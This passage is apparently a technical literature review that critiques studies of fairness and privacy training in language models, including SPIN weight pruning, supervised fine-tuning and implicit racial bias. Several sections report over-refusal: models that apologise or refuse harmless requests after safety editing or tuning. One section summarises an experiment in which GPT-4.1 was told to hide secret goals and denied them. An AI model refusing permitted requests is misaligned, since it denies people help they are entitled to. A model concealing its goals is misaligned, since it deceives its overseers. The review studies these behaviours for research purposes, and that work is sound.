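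SPIN also helped a much smaller model, the half-billion-weight version of Qwen2, raising its fairness awareness from 0.356 to 0.423 and its privacy awareness from 0.473 to 0.609. When the researchers set to zero the weights that mattered to both privacy and toxic content, the share of safe answers to questions about toxic content rose by 2.5 to 4.7 points in the three models they tested. General ability hardly changed, with the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning moving by less than one point in every 7-billion-weight model.

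In Qwen2, results improved slightly as the removal ratio r rose from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, but fairness, privacy and general ability all tended to decline at higher ratios. Wu and colleagues likewise identify the number of edited neurons as a main cause of the privacy seesaw. Applying SPIN to the attention blocks alone had almost no effect at any ratio, so Qian and colleagues conclude that the weights relevant to fairness and privacy lie mainly in the MLPs.

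The researchers used these experiments to help choose SPIN's settings, and doubled the ratio for Llama2. If they chose the ratio using scores on the test questions, SPIN had an advantage over fine-tuning, which used a single learning rate per method. The advantage was probably modest, since a fairly wide range of ratios worked.

SPIN skips training but still has to calculate gradients for every example, so it isn't especially fast. On one processor it took 26.2 minutes, compared with 19.9 for LoRA and 40.6 for full fine-tuning.

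### With 100 examples

When Qian and colleagues reduced the size of the datasets, SPIN's gains stayed roughly the same. Fine-tuning on the full data lowered fairness and, in most models, raised privacy, while fine-tuning on only 100 examples lowered both. As the data shrank, privacy generally declined, but fairness tended to recover towards its level before fine-tuning.

The damage to fairness became smaller with fewer fairness examples, so a shortage of data does not explain the recovery. If the examples had been teaching fairness, having fewer of them should have lowered fairness awareness, just as having fewer privacy examples lowered privacy awareness.

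One would expect this if the training itself caused the damage, because less data also means fewer updates. Full fine-tuning made 750 updates on the complete mixture of fairness and privacy examples. With a tenth of the data and the same settings, it would make 75, and LoRA would make about 19.

Privacy scores ended below their starting level after training on 100 examples but, in most models, above it after training on the full data. Early updates might disrupt the models' existing safety behavior, lowering both the privacy and fairness scores. Further updates might then teach the privacy answers well enough to outweigh this loss, while the fairness examples, for unknown reasons, may teach too little to do the same.

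This account fits a general loss of safety training better than a conflict between fairness and privacy. The result is hard to explain by such a conflict for the same reason as Llama2's, where both scores fell. The 100 examples may also have been an unlucky selection, and repeating the run with several different selections would show how much the selection matters.

SPIN can work with less data because it only has to rank weights. Averages over 100 examples are about three times as noisy as averages over 1,000, but SPIN selects only roughly 29 of 58.7 million weights, and weights that extreme probably stand out even in noisy averages. Some may stand out on almost any text. The list for ordinary instructions should identify these, although it is based on only 128 examples.

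### With harmful answers only

Qian and colleagues also tested both methods on three models using only harmful data, such as a question that invites a stereotype paired with an answer that supplies one. SPIN still raised both fairness and privacy awareness, while fine-tuning on the same data failed.

SFT was very unlikely to succeed here because the training rewards the model for repeating the stereotypes. Attackers fine-tune models on bad answers for the same reason.

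A developer who had only bad answers could ask the original model to answer the same questions again with an instruction to be fair, check the new answers, and use them for SFT. She could also pair them with the bad answers for DPO. Either method would be a more realistic baseline for SPIN than training a model to imitate the harmful answers, which a developer would not do.

SPIN works even with harmful answers, which display neither fairness awareness nor privacy awareness. Qian and colleagues say the weights it selects are related to these qualities, but its score probably responds more to the subject of the text, or to the type of question, than to good behaviour. Comparing the weights SPIN selects from good and from harmful answers would help to settle this. A large overlap would mean that the quality of the answers makes little difference to the selection.

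### The argument from mutual information

Qian and colleagues justify SPIN with a theorem about mutual information. The mutual information I[X;Y] of two variables measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero if they are independent. The theorem concerns four variables, X, Y, Z₁ and Z₂. Suppose that Z₁ and Z₂ carry information about each other even when X and Y are already known, so that I[Z₁;Z₂|X,Y] > 0. Then

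I[X;Y] < I[(X,Z₁);(Y,Z₂)]

The proof starts from the identity I[A;B] = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Applying it to the pairs (X,Z₁) and (Y,Z₂), and splitting each joint entropy by the rule H(A,B) = H(A) + H(B|A), gives

I[(X,Z₁);(Y,Z₂)] − I[X;Y] = I[Z₁;Y|X] + I[Z₂;X|Y] + I[Z₁;Z₂|X,Y]

No term on the right can be negative, and the last is positive by assumption, so the difference is positive.

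For example, let X and Y be the results of two separate coin tosses, and let Z₁ and Z₂ both be the result of a third. X and Y share no information, but the pairs (X,Z₁) and (Y,Z₂) share one bit. Deleting Z₁ and Z₂ removes that bit.

When the theorem is applied to SPIN, (X,Z₁) is the model's internal representation of a fairness question, (Y,Z₂) is its representation of a privacy question, and Z₁ and Z₂ are the parts that link them. The theorem is correct, but it assumes that deleting Z₁ and Z₂ leaves X and Y unchanged. SPIN sets weights to zero, which changes the input to every later layer and so changes X and Y too. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that SPIN lowers mutual information.

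**The measurement.** To check whether it does, Qian and colleagues compared the models' last layers before and after SPIN. Mutual information is hard to estimate for such long lists of numbers, so they used a substitute, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

HSIC = tr(K_X H K_Y H) / (n − 1)²

Here n is the number of question pairs. K_X holds the similarity between every two fairness representations, and K_Y does the same for privacy. H is a matrix that subtracts averages, and tr sums the diagonal entries. HSIC is high if fairness questions i and j tend to be similar whenever privacy questions i and j are similar. HSIC fell in all four models after SPIN, and changing the width of the similarity function did not alter that conclusion.

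The formula requires each fairness question to be paired with a privacy question. Salad-Bench has 2,165 fairness questions and 657 privacy questions, with no natural way to match them, and Qian and colleagues do not state how they did so. If they drew the two questions in each pair independently, the model's representations of them would also be independent, because it processes each question separately. Their mutual information would then be exactly zero both before and after SPIN.

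HSIC can still fall in that case, because an estimate from a limited sample is above zero even for independent variables. Its expected value is then roughly

(1 − a)(1 − b) / n

where a is the average similarity among the fairness representations and b is the average among the privacy representations. Suppose there are 600 pairs, and both averages rise from 0.6 to 0.7 after SPIN. The expected estimate falls from 0.00027 to 0.00015, although the mutual information is zero throughout. A model that begins more of its answers with the same apology could well have more similar representations in its last layer.

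If the researchers instead matched the questions by their position in the files, HSIC could reflect the way the benchmark's creators ordered them. Shuffling one set of questions many times and recalculating HSIC would be a simple check. If the shuffled values were as high as the original and fell as much after SPIN, the measurement would not be evidence of decoupling.

Even a real fall in mutual information would not imply better answers, because a model that represented every question identically would have zero mutual information and be useless. Fairness and privacy also overlap for good reasons. For instance, guessing a stranger's religion from his name may violate both.

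SPIN's effect on the trade-off is also uncertain, because Qian and colleagues applied it to the original chat models, before any training on privacy examples. The higher scores in those models do not show that the removed weights cause the trade-off in fine-tuning. A direct test would apply SPIN first and then fine-tune on privacy examples. If those weights cause the trade-off, fairness should no longer fall.

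### More apologies and refusals

After SPIN, Qwen2 used phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often in answers to both fairness and privacy questions. It also used "is a stereotype" and "all individuals" more often in fairness answers, and "respect people's privacy" and "not have access to" more often in privacy answers. Qian and colleagues interpret these changes as greater sensitivity to fairness and privacy.

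These results could also mean that the model refuses more readily, which raises its scores on the awareness tests. Qian and colleagues cite research on over-refusal but did not measure it. Their tests of general ability would not reliably detect over-refusal, because most are multiple-choice and compare the probabilities of listed options. A model can do well on them and still refuse harmless requests in conversation.

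Some of the printed answers suggest that part of the gain came from replacing faulty output with a refusal. One user asked which race or ethnic group the model would call "backward". The original Qwen2 repeated a sentence about a list of countries until it reached its length limit. The modified version avoided the insult but gave an odd reason, saying that it could not discuss politics. If the original model rambled because the researchers had left out its chat template, restoring the template alone might have fixed the answer.

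In another example, a user asked whether the model could identify a nephew by his voice. The original model gave a general explanation of voice recognition and scored 0. The modified model answered that it could not process audio. This seems to be little gain in privacy, since the original answer identified nobody.

Meng and colleagues measured over-refusal in the modified models they tested, using XSTest, a set that includes harmless prompts with alarming wording. Their results for DAMA are the most relevant to SPIN because DAMA also changes a model's weights directly, in this case to reduce gender bias. With DAMA, over-refusal rose by 20% in the 7-billion-weight model and 16% in the 13-billion-weight one, relative to the unmodified versions. Over-refusal also rose after further training, by 18% in a Mistral model that another team had fine-tuned with SFT to reduce gender bias and by 10%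 in one trained with DPO.

Meng and colleagues also found that after one model went through unlearning of hazardous knowledge, its risk on direct questions about privacy fell by 37%, but it disclosed private details from a collection of Enron emails 27% more often. Qian and colleagues tested SPIN only on direct questions, so they would not have noticed a similar increase in disclosures.

SPIN also makes the same change for every conversation. In *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem criticise most methods that remove neurons to reduce bias for being static in this way. This limitation is serious for contextual privacy, because a model made more cautious in general would withhold more information about a patient from her specialist as well as from her employer.

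### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Qian and colleagues trace the trade-off to the superposition hypothesis, which was the standard view when they did their experiments. Anthropic (2023) cites the well-known example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread such evidence. He now thinks that the neuron detects a V shape common to both images, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a magazine report on the essay. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, counting positive and negative activations separately. He warns that these figures depend on the threshold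 for a weak activation and on what counts as one job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, separate the inputs that activate a neuron from what the neuron adds to the model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two prompts that have almost nothing in common, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name John both times.

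The weights that SPIN removes may behave similarly. A question that invites a racial stereotype has little in common with a request for a home address, but "I'm sorry" is a plausible start to both answers. A weight that affected how readily the model apologised would score high on both sets of examples without mixing unrelated concepts. If removing it made apologies more likely, both awareness scores would rise, which would explain SPIN's gains and the increase in apologies without any conflict between fairness and privacy. Shared weights would then be a weaker explanation for the trade-off in fine-tuning, because an update that made refusals more likely would tend to help both behaviours.

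Other research supports the view that neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons represent a model's activity about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split the activity into simpler parts. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in a newer Qwen model had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. But some had several unrelated roles, so the theory that Qian and colleagues rely on could still hold for particular neurons.

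Critics dispute how much these findings show. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. The number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if each neuron has a simple role, an answer may depend on very many of them.

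The dispute concerns whole hidden units, mostly in newer models, while SPIN removes single weights in models from 2023 and 2024. The findings therefore do not refute Qian and colleagues' explanation, but they mean that a weight's importance to both fairness and privacy is no longer good evidence that it mixes unrelated concepts.

The same research casts doubt on how much a small change to a model can remove. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that most of the unlearning methods it tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. SPIN was not designed for unlearning, and a model that refuses more often after SPIN may still contain the stereotypes and addresses it had before, which differently worded questions might bring out.

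SPIN's explanation also needs stricter controls. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, and they recommend testing every finding against explicit alternatives. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment where a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

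SPIN might raise fairness and privacy awareness even if it used almost any other two subjects to choose which weights to remove. To test this, researchers could run it on questions about cooking and geography, set the shared weights to zero, and see whether fairness and privacy awareness rise as much as before. They could also remove an equal number of weights that matter to fairness but not to privacy. Qian and colleagues compared their score with random selection and two standard pruning scores, which tests how well the score finds useful weights but not whether those weights are useful because fairness and privacy share them.

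## Cases in which supervised fine-tuning instilled the behaviour

Qian and colleagues' models became less fair after fine-tuning, but in other experiments SFT taught models to leave out personal details, refuse to write hateful text or stop guessing from stereotypes. Most of these gains appeared on tests that closely resembled the training data. The best evidence that a gain can extend to unfamiliar questions comes from a fairness study whose training data was unrelated to fairness.

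### Leaving personal details out of medical answers

In *PrivacyMind*, Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2023) studied how to fine-tune a model on medical documents so that it learns the medicine without repeating patients' names. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, three sets of medical questions and answers with 5,050 to 28,861 training examples each, and a program that marked names, organisations and addresses in the text.

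In the method they recommend, each example contains an instruction, the original answer, and a clean version of the answer in which placeholders such as NAME replace the marked words. The fine-tuned model also writes both versions, but the user sees only the clean one. On the largest dataset, the program marked 2.3% of the smaller model's tokens after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.2% after the best version of this training. Word overlap with the reference answers fell only from 0.463 to 0.453, which suggests that the answers lost little content.

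The table shows the percentage by which each method reduced the share of marked tokens, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Cells with two figures give results for two wordings of the instruction.

| Dataset and model | Instruction, no pair | Pair, clean answer first | Pair, original first | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashcards, 7B | 36 | 4, 0 | 39, 48 | 13 |
| Flashcards, 13B | 32 | 6, 4 | 47, 39 | 5 |
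| WikiDoc, 7B | 56 | 20, 19 | 49, 47 | 13 |
| WikiDoc, 13B | 41 | 16, 19 | 43, 38 | 14 |
| Patient information, 7B | 11 | 6, 14 | 18, 34 | 6 |
| Patient information, 13B | 21 | 3, 27 | 9, 12 | 4 |

Putting the original answer first worked better in five of the six rows, probably because the model could then copy that answer and replace the names. But a model trained this way writes out the personal details every time, so privacy depends on the software that hides them from the user.

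The contrast between good and bad answers may not explain the gains. An instruction to hide personal details, without a pair of answers, did worse than both original-first versions in three rows but better than both in two.

Xiao and colleagues tested the models on the remaining 15% of the same datasets, so the success is on the format used in training. The models also learned a simpler rule than contextual privacy, which is to hide names wherever they occur. The researchers point out that "Bill Gates founded Microsoft" reveals nothing private, but their program marks words by type, regardless of context. In one of their sample answers, a related method removed the name of a Nevada town from a history of chronic fatigue syndrome. Needless removals like this are the method's equivalent of over-refusal, but they raise the privacy score.

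### A few hundred safety examples among thousands of others

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked how few examples are needed to make an unsafe model safer. They used LoRA to train LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on 20,000 general examples from the Alpaca dataset plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. The safety prompts came from a public collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, most of which were refusals.

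The tests, which came from other sources, included 178 instructions that invite hateful claims about a group and 40 on controversial subjects, such as a request to explain why disabled people are inferior. Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples, at most 5% of the training data, were enough to make the answers much less harmful, according to a scoring model trained on human ratings. General ability did not decline. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, LLaMA 7B scored 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

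The safety training also caused over-refusal. With 2,000 safety examples, the model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from XSTest. Some of these prompts only sound discriminatory, such as one asking why black olives are weaker than men.

The safety behaviour also depended on the form of the request. Models trained on safety examples written as questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide") more often than models trained on safety examples written as instructions. Even the model trained without safety examples usually gave a safe reply when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it argued for the same claim when told to. A fairness test made up of questions could therefore miss much of the problem.

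Bianchi and colleagues got better results than Qian and colleagues, perhaps because their models had so little safety behaviour to lose. Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Qian and colleagues started from finished chat models, used no general examples and probably trained on weaker example answers than those from GPT-3.5. Any of these differences could explain the better results, so the same method might not improve a chat model that is already fairly safe.

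### Training on the opposite of a stereotype

A more direct way to teach fairness is to train on answers that contradict stereotypes. Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, tried this on six models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Their examples came from StereoSet, a dataset that pairs stereotyped and anti-stereotyped continuations of a sentence. In one example, a sentence about a physicist getting ready for work is followed by a description of a young woman. SFT trained the models to produce this continuation, while DPO trained them to prefer it to one describing an older white man.

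One test, FairMT-Bench, uses five-turn conversations, and judge models check the last answer for bias. After SFT, the share of unbiased answers rose by 1.8 to 6.9 percentage points in five models and fell by 6.1 in the sixth. General ability barely changed. The test counts a refusal as unbiased, so some of the gain in unbiased answers could come from refusing more.

SFT did not help on the other test, BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA). A typical item describes an office shared by a person who jogs after work and a person who uses a wheelchair, and asks which of them is productive, although the text gives no evidence either way. SFT changed the share of unbiased answers by no more than 0.3 points in three models and lowered it by 2.9 to 10 points in the others.

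The training examples explain much of this failure, because they replace one assumption about a person with another and never show a model saying that it cannot tell. The scoring also made the test hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues asked the models to choose one of two people and counted any answer that did not match the stereotype as unbiased. Choosing at random would score 50%, and five of the six models scored between 44% and 54% before fine-tuning.

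Changing the prompt worked better than SFT. Telling Llama 3.1 to think step by step and avoid bias raised its BBQ score from 52% to 83%. Developers considering SFT to reduce bias should first compare it with such a prompt.

Better training examples might help. Counterfactual data augmentation, an older method, changes gender or another attribute in existing sentences and trains the model on the results, which can be unnatural. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) uses a large model to add suitable context and discards examples that the smaller model being trained is too uncertain about. The paper reports less bias on gender benchmarks with no loss of language-modelling ability. These benchmarks do not test whether the model treats other groups more fairly.

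### Learning when a text does not settle the question

Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025), in *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, achieved much larger gains on BBQ without training on any examples about fairness. A reasoning model with 32 billion weights wrote reasoning and an answer for each question in SQuAD-v2, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the accompanying text. The researchers kept only the examples with correct answers and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4 on both the reasoning and the answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on SQuAD-v2's correct answers alone.

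They tested the models on two kinds of BBQ question. In an open question, the text does not say which person fits, so the correct response is that there is not enough information. In a settled question, the text adds a fact that determines the answer, and the model should give that answer even if it matches a stereotype. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly.

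| Training | Age, open | Age, settled | Religion, open | Religion, settled | Nationality, open | Nationality, settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 77.8 | 12.5 | 66.5 | 15.3 | 68.8 |
| Answers alone | 71.3 | 63.8 | 69.0 | 62.6 | 72.5 | 67.6 |
| Reasoning and answers | 75.8 | 93.3 | 90.2 | 90.5 | 82.5 | 96.6 |

After training on answers alone, Llama stopped guessing on open questions, but its accuracy on settled questions fell. The same happened in eight of the nine combinations of model and subject. The models had probably learned to answer too readily that the information was missing, which resembles over-refusal. When the training included reasoning, accuracy on settled questions rose in all nine combinations.

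Most of Llama's gain on open questions did not require reasoning, since training on answers alone produced between 73% and 92% of it, depending on the subject. Practice with unanswerable questions was probably the main cause. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained for general reasoning answered only 46% of the open questions about religion correctly.

Training on a fifth of the reasoning examples gave almost the same results as training on all of them. Whether the reasoning was correct mattered much more than the number of examples. After training only on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, Llama correctly answered 16% of the settled questions about age, far fewer than before training.

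The models improved on a new subject, but in a familiar format. The BBQ prompt told them to reply "Not in background" when the text lacked the information, and the prompt for training on answers alone used the same phrase. The gains were about as large when a judge model assessed the answers, so matching that phrase does not account for them. But Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that their method addresses only stereotyping that results from misreading a text, so it does not teach a model to decline a request for a racist joke.

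Fine-tuning on an unrelated subject can also leave fairness almost intact. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained GPT-4o on a small set of worked solutions to economic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The model then scored 0.97 out of 1 on both kinds of BBQ question, so training can have lowered either score by at most 0.03.

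### Varied prompts and written reasons

In the experiments by Bianchi and colleagues and by Kabra and colleagues, the content of the examples determined how far the behaviour extended. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) separately tested the effects of varying the prompts and including reasoning in the examples. It used two puzzle games and did not test fairness or privacy.

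In one of the games, Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. The models learned from 3,981 positions with one box, in which the moves were always called up, down, left and right. The researchers then gave the moves new names, such as numbers or letters, or added a second box. The table shows the success rates of a Qwen model.

| Training examples | Original game | Renamed moves | Two boxes |
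|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed names, answers only | 0.98 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Varied names, answers only | 0.91 | 0.84–0.92 | 0.33 |
| Fixed names, with reasoning | 1.00 | 0.22–0.80 | 0.57 |
| Varied names, with reasoning | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.58 |

The model in the first row had learned the game but kept using the old names for the moves. When the researchers changed the scoring to accept the old names, its success rate returned to 0.93. The model had stopped using the part of the prompt that never changed during training. Varying the names corrected this, and reasoning helped with the harder puzzle.

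These results are partly due to RL. The reasoning came from a model that had already been trained with RL on the same games, so SFT was partly copying behaviour learned through RL. Lin and colleagues also chose which saved version of each model to report by its average score on the tests, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

Evidence on safety and fairness also suggests that SFT generalises better from varied examples. In Bianchi and colleagues' experiments, training on questions transferred poorly to instructions. In *BiasFreeBench*, SFT generalised best when the examples covered every type of bias in the data, whereas DPO did about as well with gender examples alone as with all the types. Xiao and colleagues trained each model with one fixed instruction about personal details, so their models might leak more of those details if a developer worded the instruction differently.

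Developers can also use reasoning to teach written principles. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a method in which a stronger model receives a safety policy with each prompt and writes reasoning that applies it. The developers then remove the policy and fine-tune a weaker model on the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, so the weaker model has to supply the relevant rule itself. For contextual privacy, the reasoning could identify who is asking and on what terms the information was shared.

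### Behaviour that the model produces itself

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) study honesty, but their work provides evidence about on-policy data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, the assistant answers a factual question and then says truthfully whether its answer was correct. Half of the answers are wrong.

The researchers next gave the model goals that they told it to keep secret during much longer tasks. One goal was to book flights only with American Airlines, even when other airlines were cheaper. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having such a goal, while the fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, and the F1 score for detecting secret goals rose from 0 to 0.98.

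This training covered both the wrong answers and the admissions, so the model learned to make the mistakes it then admitted. Li and colleagues also trained a version on the admissions alone, keeping the wrong answers in the conversation only as context. That version revealed no details of its secret goals in any of the four tasks. They restored part of the effect by adding an instruction to answer wrongly, which made the mistakes more typical of what the model would write.

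They suggest that training on the wrong answers left the model with more to learn. The original GPT-4.1 correctly judged its answers 99% of the time in this exercise, compared with 72% after training on the wrong answers alone. Admissions would therefore change the trained model more than the original.

If this explanation is right, the most useful prompts for on-policy fairness training would be those that the model sometimes fails, because they produce both good answers to train on and errors to correct.

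The training also reduced how often the model followed the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, from 72% to 61%. Developers often put confidentiality rules in those instructions, so a similar drop could cancel out a gain in privacy.

*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) compares two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, both fine-tuned on the model's own reasoning, that differed only in their training prompts. One saw clean prompts, and the other saw prompts containing the kinds of mistakes that language learners make. The second was more accurate on a separate reasoning test but showed significantly more bias on BBQ, even when the BBQ prompts were clean. Training on the model's own reasoning therefore did not prevent the flawed prompts from increasing bias.

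### Contrasting answers and general data

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to train on bad answers as well as good ones. In *BiasFreeBench*, DPO usually reduced bias more than SFT, and Xu and colleagues suggest this is because DPO also uses the bad answers. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, however, DPO reduced leaks by only 4% to 14%, usually much less than SFT did with an instruction to hide personal details. Bad answers may be most useful when it is hard to infer from good examples alone what to avoid. They may have added little in the privacy experiments because replacing a name with a placeholder is easy to learn from good examples.

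Bianchi and colleagues always included general data in training, so its contribution is unknown. It may have limited over-refusal by showing the model many requests that it should grant. However, general data can also do harm, since Goel and colleagues found that training for helpfulness can weaken contextual privacy.

*PrivAct* (2026) used preference learning to train models on PrivacyLens, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out tasks that involve private information. Without further training, the models also did better on ConfAIde, a different kind of benchmark that mainly tests reasoning about what different people know and should be told. Running SFT on the good answers from the same scenarios would show how much of this transfer depends on preference learning and how much on the scenarios.

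## Alignment that reduced stated racial bias and raised implicit bias

A model may reject an openly stated stereotype but still follow it in a task that does not seem to be about fairness. Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, the prejudice people express when asked, from implicit bias, the automatic associations that appear in indirect tests. For a language model, the terms describe only its answers. It shows explicit bias when it agrees with a stated stereotype, and implicit bias when it links a group with stereotyped words or choices.

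*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured explicit and implicit bias in two versions of Llama 3 70B, the base model, which was only pretrained, and the aligned chat model, which Meta had trained further to be helpful and safe. Explicit bias against Black people fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.13% in the aligned one, while implicit bias rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. But when the prompts used people's names instead of the words "black" and "white", the aligned model's implicit bias was only 38.5%.

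### Two tests of one stereotype

Sun and colleagues wrote 9,232 prompts in matched pairs. In one implicit prompt, the model must write "black" after one of the words "walkman" and "grenade" and "white" after the other. In the matching explicit prompt, it rates from 1 to 5 how much it agrees that white is more related to "grenade" and black to "walkman", or the reverse. Other prompts use pleasant and unpleasant adjectives, or words for innocence and guilt.

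The explicit score is the share of answers that endorse the link between "black" and the negative word, so it should be near 0%. The implicit score is the share of answers that make this link, and a model with no preference would score 50%. With names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model linked the Black name to the negative word less than half the time. Refusals could have lowered this score, because the scoring counts them as unbiased.

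The rise from 64.1% to 91.4% may overstate how much the associations changed. Sun and colleagues recorded only each model's most probable answer, which shows the direction of a preference but not its size. A model with a 55% probability of linking "black" with the negative word in every prompt would score 100%.

Base models are also poor at following instructions, and this one may often have chosen by word order, which the researchers randomised. If it followed word order in 72% of prompts and the stereotype in the rest, it would score 64%. Alignment could then have raised the score just by making the model do the task properly. The base model's explicit score of 49.6% has a similar weakness, since agreeing or disagreeing at random would produce about the same result.

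### Black and white as colours

Sun and colleagues propose that the aligned model treats "black" and "white" as colours when the text is ambiguous. Its habit of avoiding racial stereotypes then has nothing to respond to. They looked for evidence inside the smaller Llama 3 8B, using a technique called activation patching:

1. Run an implicit prompt and save the model's internal activations for "black" and "white".
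2. Insert these activations into a new prompt, in place of a word that the model must classify as referring to race or colour.
3. Measure how much the probabilities of the answers "race" and "color" change.

The "race blind score" is the change for "color" minus the change for "race", averaged over the layers. A positive score means the activations pushed the model towards colour.

| Source of the activations | Aligned model | Base model |
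|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", ambiguous | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| "Black" and "white", labelled as colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Racial names | −0.345 | −0.038 |

In the aligned model, the ambiguous words behaved almost exactly like words labelled as colours. Sun and colleagues interpret the base model's near-zero scores as awareness of both meanings. But that model scored about the same for names and for labelled colours, where only one meaning makes sense, so it may have been bad at the classification question. The table is therefore good evidence that the aligned model treats the words as colours, but weaker evidence that alignment caused this.

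A second technique, SelfIE, gets a model to describe its own activations in words. On implicit prompts, the aligned model produced 74.4% fewer descriptions related to race than the base model. It also produced about 60% fewer on explicit prompts, but in the 70B tests it was less biased than the base model on those prompts, so a drop in racial descriptions does not by itself lead to more biased answers.

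If the proposed mechanism is right, the 91.4% mostly measures associations with a colour. When prompted to consider black and white purely as colours, the aligned model scored nearly the same, at 93.6%. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That standard is reasonable for text the public will read, but the result with names is more relevant for predicting how a model treats Black people.

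Work on reasoning models also suggests that ambiguity matters. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) used a similar word test, scored from −1 to 1, where 0 is unbiased. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18, while Gemini's and Llama's hardly changed. Reasoning had the least effect on stereotypes about skin tone. Apsel and Jones suggest this is because words such as "dark" and "light" have common meanings unrelated to people.

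### Training the model to connect the words with race

If the missing racial meaning caused the bias, supplying it should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues first replaced the aligned 8B model's activations for "black" and "white" with activations taken from the phrase "Race: black and white". Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement reduced bias most in early layers and had little effect after layer 18.

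They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 431 examples written by GPT-4o. In one example, the input is a question about whether white and black receive the same consideration at work, and the answer is about how employers treat White and Black employees. This ordinary SFT reduced bias more than replacing the activations did.

| Aligned Llama 3 8B | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Bias on BBQ | No clear answer |
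|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 97.3% | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
| Early layers trained | 42.3% | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| Late layers trained | 58.7% | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |

Training all the layers brought explicit bias down to 0.5%, but 16.8% of responses then gave no clear answer.

The fine-tuning results only partly support the proposed mechanism. Training the late layers greatly reduced implicit bias, although replacing activations there had done little. The examples may have taught the model to discuss discrimination whenever it saw the two words, and its answers to new word tests began to mention racial perspectives. Sun and colleagues do not report a comparison run with 431 examples on another subject, so it is unclear how much of the drop in bias came from disrupting the model's usual answers.

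Another problem is that the researchers studied the mechanism in the aligned 8B model, which lacked the contrast they wanted to explain. Before fine-tuning, its explicit bias was 61.1%, compared with 8.13% for the 70B model.

### Llama 3.2 during preference learning

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, trained the 1- and 3-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3.2 using DPO with LoRA on a public dataset of preferences about harmless answers. They measured explicit and implicit bias every 100 steps. Explicit bias fell to near zero, while implicit bias stayed within a narrow range.

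In their implicit test, the model fills two gaps in a sentence, such as one that links one person with "good" and another with "bad", by choosing from a shuffled list of names from two groups. An answer counts as stereotyped only if both choices match the stereotype. For the explicit test, the researchers put the groups into the sentence and ask how far the model agrees with the statement.

Zhao and colleagues also tested six large chat models and found that the strength of the implicit bias depended heavily on the subject. Between 73% and 100% of answers about gender and occupation were stereotyped, compared with 27% to 46% of answers about race. With five names from each group, picking two at random would give a stereotyped answer 28% of the time (5/10 × 5/9). A model that always picked one name from each group but otherwise chose at random would score 50%. The racial scores are therefore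 weak evidence of bias against Black people, much like Sun and colleagues' result with names.

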